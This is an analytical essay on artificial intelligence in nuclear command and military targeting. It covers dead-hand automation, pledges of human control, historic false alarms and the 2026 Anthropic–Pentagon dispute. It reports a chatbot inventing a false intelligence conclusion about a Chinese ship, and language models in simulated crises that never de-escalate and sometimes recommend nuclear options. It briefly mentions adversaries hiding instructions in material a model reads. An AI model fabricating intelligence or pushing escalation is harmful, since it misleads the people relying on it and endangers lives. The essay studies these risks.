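In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They feared that faster, stealthier weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz place the proposal among those driven by fear of decapitation.

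It is a strange fit for the country with perhaps the most secure second strike. American submarines could still retaliate after an attack on Washington, so the danger is that nobody with the authority to give the order would survive. The United States has prepared for that by relying on people, including a line of presidential successors and officers in airborne command posts. Others who worry about American vulnerability have proposed more weapons instead of more automation. Saalman cites a 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that warned that AI and better sensors might expose the submarines and suggested exploring intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers.

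A North Korean law of September 2022 requires the country's nuclear forces to strike back "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers their command system. The same law puts the forces under Kim Jong Un's sole command. North Korea has nearly all the reasons to automate that Horowitz and colleagues list. Its arsenal is small, its conventional forces are outmatched, one man holds all the authority, and South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war.

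But the law does not require that a computer launch the weapons. Officers with standing orders to fire if they lost contact with Pyongyang would satisfy it. Outsiders know almost nothing about the equipment. Whether or not an automatic system exists, a published law can make an enemy hesitate, which a secret system like Perimeter could not do.

### Giving up the power to back down

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when both sides can retaliate, because carrying one out would be suicidal. If Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons unless NATO abandoned an ally, NATO's leaders might reasonably expect Russia to back down. A leader who had handed the decision to a machine could not back down, so the threat would be more believable. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one forces the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering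 wheel.

The threat can work even if the other side doubts that the machine exists. Suppose NATO's leaders would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of nuclear attack to defend an ally. They put the chance that a Russian president would carry out the threat at 2 per cent, so they intervene. Then Russia announces an automatic system that is certain to fire if they do. They think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the announcement is true. The risk they face is now

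0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118,

or nearly 12 per cent, and they stay out.

A state that only wants to keep what it has can use the same device, for instance by announcing that any attack on its air defences will trigger a nuclear response. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a government losing on the battlefield might also be tempted to use it, because it may feel it has to gamble. If its bluff fails, or a sensor wrongly registers an exercise as an intervention, a real machine would start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

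Automation is also a poor way to convince enemies that a state can no longer back down, because they can't see the software. The state will not show them the source code for fear that they will find a weakness. If it automates but can't prove it, it loses the ability to stop without gaining any influence over the other side. Opponents also have good reason to suspect a bluff, since a bluff they believed would bring the state the same benefit with none of the danger. They might still take the claim seriously if spies confirmed it, or if it came from a dictator known to distrust his generals.

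### How British politicians and voters responded

In an experiment described in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more effective. They surveyed more than 100 sitting British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it intervenes. A randomly chosen group read that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors detected an intervention. The others read that humans controlled the weapons as usual. The researchers then asked whether the threat was credible and whether Britain should respect Russia's red line.

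Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch when the threat was automated. Automation also raised support for backing down among MPs by nine points, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable than the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have left the MPs' best guess about the danger unchanged but made them less sure of it, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. That uncertainty may have led some to prefer backing down.

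The result for the public is much more reliable than the result for MPs. If the researchers divided 1,000 people into two equal groups and asked a yes-or-no question, chance would rarely produce a gap of seven points. With 100 MPs, a gap of nine points or more would appear about a third of the time even if automation had no effect. The article gives no margins of error, and the full design may have been more precise than this rough calculation assumes. Still, the finding about MPs should count as tentative until someone replicates it.

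Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest, and many people in both groups gave the same answer whichever threat they read. The scenario also presented the automated system as a fact, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe it existed. And MPs filling in a survey have no intelligence briefings and can't consult allies, so the experiment measures a first reaction more than a decision in a crisis.

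### The case that leaders will never do it

The AI Frontiers article argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later. It partly responds to a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. In the article's view, such simulations assume a transfer of control that would never happen, because politicians are too confident in their own judgement to let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. A democratic leader who proposed automation would face public outrage.

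The article also argues that armed forces buy AI to save money or staff, or to get better at things they do badly, and that none of these pressures applies to nuclear warfighting. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of which they first had to find. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published found none for AI in nuclear decisions.

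*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some projects continue, such as using AI to protect nuclear communications from hackers. Even people who want more AI in nuclear planning tend to oppose giving it control over launch. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI models to predict how enemies would react to American strikes but says humans should never let the models choose a course of action.

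Perimeter is a difficult case for the argument. The Soviet leaders who approved it were arranging what would happen if they were dead, so they gave up no decision they expected to make in person. A confident leader may care a great deal about being obeyed after death. The system also did not depend on a motive to cut costs or staff. In 1993, when Russia was poor, Blair wrote that the country was lavishing resources on Perimeter.

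The article points out that there is no data from past nuclear wars to train an AI on. That is a good reason not to let a neural network judge whether an attack is under way, but Perimeter followed rules its designers wrote and needed no training data. The Chinese requests are also weak evidence about secret programmes. They suggest that nuclear decisions are not a priority in China's open military research, but a search of published Soviet procurement notices would presumably have missed Perimeter.

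In other ways, Perimeter supports the article. The Soviet Union had strong motives to automate and few public critics, yet it seems to have kept people in the system and left it switched off until a crisis. The argument is most persuasive about decisions that leaders expect to be alive to make, so it applies well to the Estonian scenario, in which a Russian president would have to let sensors decide whether to start a war that would probably kill him. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to go that far. A false claim to have automated seems a more likely danger than a real system built for blackmail, and automatic retaliation after a decapitation strike seems more likely than either kind of machine that fires first.

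### What pledges of human control leave open

The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear decisions was a political commitment by two leaders, one of whom left office two months later. Neither country can inspect the other's software to check compliance. Saalman notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control returned to an older, vaguer formula, human control of "relevant weapons systems", without applying it specifically to nuclear ones.

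The United States put something similar into law in Section 1638 of its defence act for 2025, which declares a policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for it, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons under human judgement. By Encode's account, no earlier law governed AI in American nuclear weapons systems. Congress can now hold officials to the policy, but a declaration of policy is weaker than a ban, and a later Congress can change it. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by banning federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

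In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command. More than 110 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons. Assembly resolutions do not bind states. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz were still calling for a legally binding agreement among the nuclear powers, which each country would also write into its own law.

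American policy has so far stayed the same under a new president, at least on paper. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, repeated to Congress the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. However, the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman thinks its emphasis on competing in AI may mean American positions are changing.

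None of these pledges specifies whether a decision made in advance counts as a human decision. In the version of Perimeter with duty officers, a person chooses to launch after the attack, so the system would appear to comply with the Biden–Xi statement. In Blair's version, the team only follows a procedure, but a government could still claim that humans made the decision when the General Staff activated the system. North Korea could make the same claim about a plan its leaders had approved. To rule out dead hands, a pledge would have to require that a person with the authority to refuse decide whether to launch after the attack has happened.

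The pledges also place almost no limits on advisory AI. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Peters imagines American commanders asking a model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. A human would still decide, as the pledges require, but the 10 per cent estimate might be decisive, and Lin says nobody can test this kind of guess about another government.

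Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would prefer governments to promise a level of safety, such as keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million a year, whatever mix of people and machines a state uses. Engineers would trace each way an error could spread, then multiply together the probabilities that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose AI in a warning network falsely reports an attack once a year. If automatic checks miss such an error one time in 1,000, and officers then miss it one time in 100, the risk is one in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the proposed limit.

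That method would show when a human approves every launch but rarely notices a mistake. But it depends on failure rates that nobody has measured in a real nuclear crisis, and on safeguards that may fail together. Saltini and Pan admit that the risk may be impossible to quantify with confidence, and they would also take that as evidence that promises of human control are inadequate. They expect states that feel at a disadvantage to accept more risk from AI in exchange for speed, so the governments with the most reason to automate would probably be the last to agree to a strict limit.

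Weakening those governments' motive to automate may be more useful. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces, since a country that is sure it can retaliate has less need of a dead hand. The United States would benefit if China and North Korea felt confident enough to leave their missiles under human control, but American planners also want to be able to find and destroy those missiles in a war. Better AI for finding them would give both countries another reason to automate.

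## How AI reaches nuclear decisions through intelligence and warning

AI can change what a government believes about its enemies, even if humans control every missile. Nuclear safeguards such as coded locks, the two-person rule and certification do little to prevent this, because they apply to the weapons and to the people and equipment that handle them. An intelligence analyst needs neither a launch code nor a second person to ask a chatbot for a summary of intercepted messages. If the summary is wrong and nobody notices, the error may pass into a report, then into a briefing that combines several reports, and finally into a conversation between a president and his advisers, who may not know that AI was involved.

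Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that governments can ban automated launch fairly easily, but that hidden influences on intelligence are much harder to find. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to sort drone footage. He points out that nuclear command has no clear boundary. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and a huge number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could. American doctrine also lists "situation monitoring" among the functions of nuclear command. This includes gathering information on possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and important events anywhere in the world, so almost any intelligence report might matter to nuclear command.

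### What the United States is adding

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment whether or not it adds AI. Hays describes a 1960s-era design with many analog components that engineers are only now converting to digital technology. Its designers never planned for large conventional clashes between India and Pakistan, or for Israel shooting down missiles in space. Planners want AI partly because modern satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can read during a crisis, and partly because faster missiles leave less time to read it. Digital equipment makes AI easier to add, but it gives hackers new ways in.

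Some systems are already in service. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile-warning systems use rule-based software to recognise a launch and calculate the missile's path, and that people then check the result. It also describes Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which NORAD previously kept in separate systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes a use outside the command system, where the agency that maintains American warheads uses AI to model how they age. Mistakes there are less urgent because engineers usually have years to find them.

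Other tools are still in development. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

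AI that helps commanders decide what to do is mostly still at the planning stage. General Cotton told Congress in a March 2025 statement that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems. The government's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not mentioned AI.

Shanahan nevertheless wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Mishra and Reiner count fixed-rule software as AI, and by that definition AI has been part of missile warning for decades. But Cotton's statement is evidence of an intention to use machine learning as well, which is evidence against Shanahan's claim unless tools that only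 help people decide count as indirect use. Shanahan considers indirect use, through systems adjacent to nuclear command, almost certain.

### Three false alarms

Officers have had to overrule faulty warning computers several times. In November 1979, a training tape got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the attack wasn't real.

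On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing without any pattern and differed from those at other command centres. The warning sensors had detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had been replacing zeros with twos in the count of incoming missiles.

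On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop.

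In each of these false alarms, the people who doubted the machine could check its report against something it had not produced, such as a call to a radar station or their own idea of how a nuclear war would start. AI that merges every source into one assessment could remove that check. If every command centre's screen in 1980 had relied on the same merged assessment, the screens would have shown the same number of incoming missiles, and the officers would have had one less reason for suspicion.

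### How often an alarm would be real

The officers were also right to be sceptical because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose a state faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack on any given day. Its warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of raising a false alarm. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the state should expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms are therefore real, even though the system is right on 99.9 per cent of days.

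In general, if *a* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* is the chance of detecting one and *f* is the daily chance of a false alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Changing one assumption at a time shows which improvements matter:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms are 10 times rarer | 9% |
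| False alarms are 100 times rarer | 50% |
| The daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 | 91% |
| A second, equally good and fully independent system also raises an alarm | 91% |
| The second system repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 9% |

Better detection hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms. A second system helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first system's, but it loses most of its value if it shares even a tenth of the first system's false alarms. Two sensors that send their data through the same AI model could easily share that many.

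The row with a 1 in 100 chance of attack might describe a severe crisis. An alarm from the same equipment is then much more likely to be real, but a leader can't learn from the warning sensors which situation applies. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

Leaders get much of that context from intelligence reports, so an error in a report can distort how they interpret a warning. Suppose a false report persuades a president that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 100, when it is really 1 in 100,000. If the warning system then raises an alarm, the president will think it is 91 per cent likely to be real, although the true figure is 1 per cent. The president has reasoned correctly and the warning system has performed no worse than usual, but the report, which came from an office with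 no connection to missile warning, was wrong.

### Why people may miss the machine's mistakes

Automation bias makes the problem worse, because people who trust a machine are less likely to catch its false alarms. In the example, suppose that officers review every alarm and wrongly accept 1 per cent of the false ones. A false alarm then reaches the leader about once in 274 years. Now suppose that AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but officers trust the system so much that they accept half of them. A false alarm then reaches the leader about once in 55 years, five times as often as before. For the AI to reduce the number of false alarms that reach the leader, officers must still catch more than nine in ten.

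Officers also get less practice as false alarms become rarer. An officer in the original example would see one every few years. With the better software, many would never see one while in the job, so they might have no experience of the machine being wrong.

Keating cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 about Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets in Gaza. According to the report, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices early in the war, despite evidence that as many as one in ten were wrong. Someone who approved every choice would have been right at least nine times in ten, which may make checking feel like a waste of effort. In nuclear warning, by contrast, most alarms are false, so an officer who dismissed them all would nearly always be right. But the officer would also dismiss a real attack, which no armed force could accept.

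The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may also speed up decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. Even an officer who distrusted the software might then have no time to act on that distrust.

The acceptance rates in the example are invented, but a government could try to measure the real ones. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI together with its human operators in conditions close to real use, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also wants testers to attack the system, because an enemy could tamper with training data or hide instructions in the material a model reads. Such tests would be useful, though no exercise can make officers believe they may have minutes to live. Shanahan doubts that any current simulation could reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

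### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

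The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarises what those sources described. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and made up the conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the answer as an official report, and sent it up the chain of command. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely. They found the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation.

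According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. One of its sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement. Boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a diplomatic crisis with China, but it is unclear whether it would have led to fighting.

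Keating notes that CNN's account leaves unclear exactly how officials discovered the error, which matters for judging the danger. A routine check that caught this report would probably catch others, but if officials found the error only because someone happened to become curious, the next false report may get through.

Bad intelligence is much older than AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming centre at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of the data behind it. The analyst's second use of AI may have added to the problem, because commanders could not tell from a report in the usual format that its main claim came from a chatbot.

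The analyst had no profit to make and didn't have to defeat any safeguard. Office workers take shortcuts like this every day, so many people could repeat it. If 10,000 analysts each wrote 100 AI-assisted reports a year, and one report in a million contained a grave falsehood that nobody caught, about one such report would get through every year. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had already happened and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching AI mistakes when they choose targets.

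A year before the story came out, Shanahan proposed that American leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Such a disclosure might have led somebody to check the cargo before the aircraft took off. But his rule would probably not have covered this report, which supported a conventional naval operation. A useful rule would have to apply to intelligence in general, and the AI label would have to stay attached to a claim when somebody copied it into another report.

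### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Agahi reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports more than 170, most of them children.

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to help choose targets. The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and can suggest which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. In late 2024 it gained a version of Anthropic's Claude, which let commanders generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested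 about 1,000 targets on the first day.

The investigation found serious faults in the data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. American intelligence had listed the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old images and did not correct the entry.

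AI's part is much less certain. Klare says Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". They had an interest in defending a system they were still using, but their explanation is plausible because the outdated entry could have misled a human planner just as easily. Nobody has established whether commanders used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

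Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The change suggests that Maven could pass on outdated information, but doesn't prove that it did so in Minab.

The speed of the campaign may have mattered even if AI did not select the school. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, so more than 20 people would have to work around the clock to finish in a day. Planners had presumably checked many targets before the war. But a system that can produce a new list in minutes puts pressure on the people who check it, and adding reviewers is slower and more expensive than asking the software for more targets.

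### What these cases mean for nuclear decisions

The ship and the school were conventional cases, and a nuclear decision would have more safeguards. American missile warning uses different kinds of sensor and a series of conferences, and a president would presumably want much stronger evidence before using a nuclear weapon than a commander would before boarding a ship. So neither case shows that a chatbot's mistake could easily cause a nuclear launch.

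However, a mistake involving conventional forces could start a crisis in which leaders begin to consider nuclear weapons. If American troops had boarded the ship and China had responded with force, both governments would have had good reason to think a nuclear attack was more likely. Any false alarm in the following days would have looked more convincing.

Officials also had time to recheck the intelligence about the ship, because aircraft and boarding teams take time to reach a vessel. A missile alert may leave 15 minutes, which is too little time to trace a claim back to its origin. Intelligence therefore has to be checked when it first enters the system.

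More time alone is not enough to prevent errors, though. The military had about seven years to correct its entry for the school in Minab. An analyst noticed the change almost at the start, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Planners choose most nuclear targets years in advance, which should make errors easier to catch, but a nuclear target list could still contain the same kind of error, with or without AI.

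Shanahan's larger worry is that small errors will combine as more AI systems pass information to one another. Suppose one model mislabels a vehicle in a satellite image, a second counts the vehicle as a missile launcher, and a third infers from the launcher count that an enemy is preparing to attack. An officer who checks only the last step might find nothing wrong. The officer may also mistake the three outputs for separate pieces of evidence, although all depend on the same mislabelled image.

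### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can also give dangerous advice when its facts are correct. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about 76 crises. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers, but either using or threatening nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. When asked the same question five times with the options in random order, models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. The benchmark has no answers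 from human experts for comparison, and newer models may behave differently. Jensen and colleagues don't think anyone should let these models decide, and the AI Frontiers article describes this as unlikely for any government, but both points are about decisions rather than advice. On about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once could get either.

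### How better information could lower the risk

There is a good case for using AI in warning despite these dangers. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, and Agahi suggests that AI could search sensor readings for patterns that indicate broken equipment. It could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. If such tools cut false alarms to a tenth and officers stayed alert, the leader in the earlier example would face a tenth as many. The Federation of American Scientists adds that faster processing could give decision-makers more time.

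The three historical alarms suggest that AI would help most with interpreting satellite data. An ordinary error check on the messages could have caught the faulty chip in 1980 without any machine learning. AI is better suited to the 1983 alarm because satellites have recorded many rocket launches and a great deal of reflected sunlight, which engineers can use to train and test a model. No such data exist for a nuclear war, so a government could use AI to identify whether a bright spot is a rocket and leave people to judge whether the country is under attack.

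AI might also have prevented the strike in Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to review. The analyst's note from 2019 never reached the commanders, and software is good at finding a forgotten note among millions of records. On this view, the American military had automated its databases too little relative to its targeting.

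Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, help monitor arms control agreements and make warheads safer. He still expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them. Both can be true because the effect depends on what a government does with the time AI saves. If AI finishes its analysis three minutes sooner, leaders can spend those minutes questioning the result, or commanders can plan to act three minutes earlier.

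A cautious design would keep the AI's assessment separate from the raw satellite and radar reports, so that officers could still compare them as they did in 1979. A government could also use AI only to find reasons for doubting an alarm, such as a faulty sensor or a recent rocket test that looked similar. This software could not raise a false alarm itself, but leaders might ignore a real attack because of it. The United States could take that risk more easily than China because its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is more secure.

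## Who sets the limits when companies sell to the military

Private companies build most of the AI that intelligence and warning staff use, and selling to nuclear forces was profitable long before AI. In 2026 the defence company Raytheon won an $8 billion contract for strategic communications terminals, and Amentum, an engineering contractor, won one worth up to $5.24 billion for missile support. Neither contract is for AI, but they show that many companies make money from keeping nuclear missiles ready, connected and up to date, even though none makes money from a launch.

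### What a contractor can influence

A contractor can influence what equipment the military buys, but it doesn't choose targets, set alert levels, certify its own equipment or decide whether to use a weapon. Officials who write the requirements for a new terminal need to know what is technically possible, and the people who know best often work for the companies that will bid. After delivery, the contractor usually understands the equipment better than its customer does, so it is well placed to suggest upgrades. It can also lobby Congress to fund them.

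A contractor could gradually bring AI into a nuclear system even if nobody wanted a machine to make launch decisions. For example, the company that maintains a terminal might offer software that predicts faults, and a few years later offer software that reroutes messages around damage. Both are reasonable products, but the second probably uses AI for control rather than advice.

The government has more power over a military contractor than a hospital has over its software supplier, because the government is nearly the contractor's only customer. It can refuse an upgrade, demand tests or give the next contract to another company. A contractor that caused a scandal in one nuclear programme would put its other contracts at risk.

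### Buying AI made for everyone

A missile terminal is built to order for a government, which specifies what it must do, pays for its development and can demand to see the design. Private companies, by contrast, build general-purpose AI models for a mass market, and the armed forces buy them afterwards.

The military is therefore a less important customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or at most about $100 million a year. The two nuclear contracts of 2026 are together worth up to 66 times as much as that agreement. When the government later tried to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors as well, the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value.

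The Pentagon can't see why a model gives the answers it does, and the developer may know little about how the military uses it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic could not see the prompts that military users typed into Claude Gov, its version for national security work. A monitoring tool gave the prompts risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't see those either, and the tool couldn't block anything. Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

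The nuclear weapons complex had also begun using general-purpose AI. When the government turned against Anthropic in 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used the company's AI. It is unclear from the instruction what the teams were using the AI for, and it may have been something as harmless as drafting reports.

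### The question about an incoming missile

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

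In early December, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, tested the second limit with a hypothetical question. He asked whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence.

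A defence official gave a different version in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. In this account, the meeting was in January, the threat was a single intercontinental missile, and Amodei's answer amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called the accusation "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

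The December date has better support. In a court declaration, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. This also supports his version of the answer, although he was a party to the dispute and made the statement after Anthropic had sued. Both sides may be partly right. Amodei could have offered a standing exception for missile defence and a phone call for unforeseen emergencies, and Michael could have taken the second offer as the answer to his question. By late February Amodei was telling the Pentagon that it could use Claude to automate missile defence, so they no longer disagreed about the hypothetical.

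The question was about shooting down an incoming missile. An interceptor fired by mistake might destroy an aircraft or alarm another government, but it would not destroy a city, as launching a nuclear missile could. A real attack might also leave no time for a person to approve each shot. A company could therefore reasonably allow automation in missile defence and refuse it for other weapons. It is less clear what a language model would add to the radars and computers that already guide interceptors.

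The two sides also did not publicly disagree about nuclear launch. During the dispute, a senior defence official said a human would stay in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote the same policy into Section 1638.

### The deadline

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The same month American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid that involved Claude. Albergotti reports that an Anthropic employee then asked Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, about the model's role. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern. Amodei assured the Pentagon, apparently about the same incident, that the company had no objection to the use.

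Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence.

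Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That would mean the two sides were fighting over uses neither wanted, unless they meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance", a possibility raised in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's latest compromise included wording that would let officials ignore the safeguards at will.

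At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House.

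The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still part of the Maven targeting system. Negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "we are very close here", but they never signed it.

### Two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

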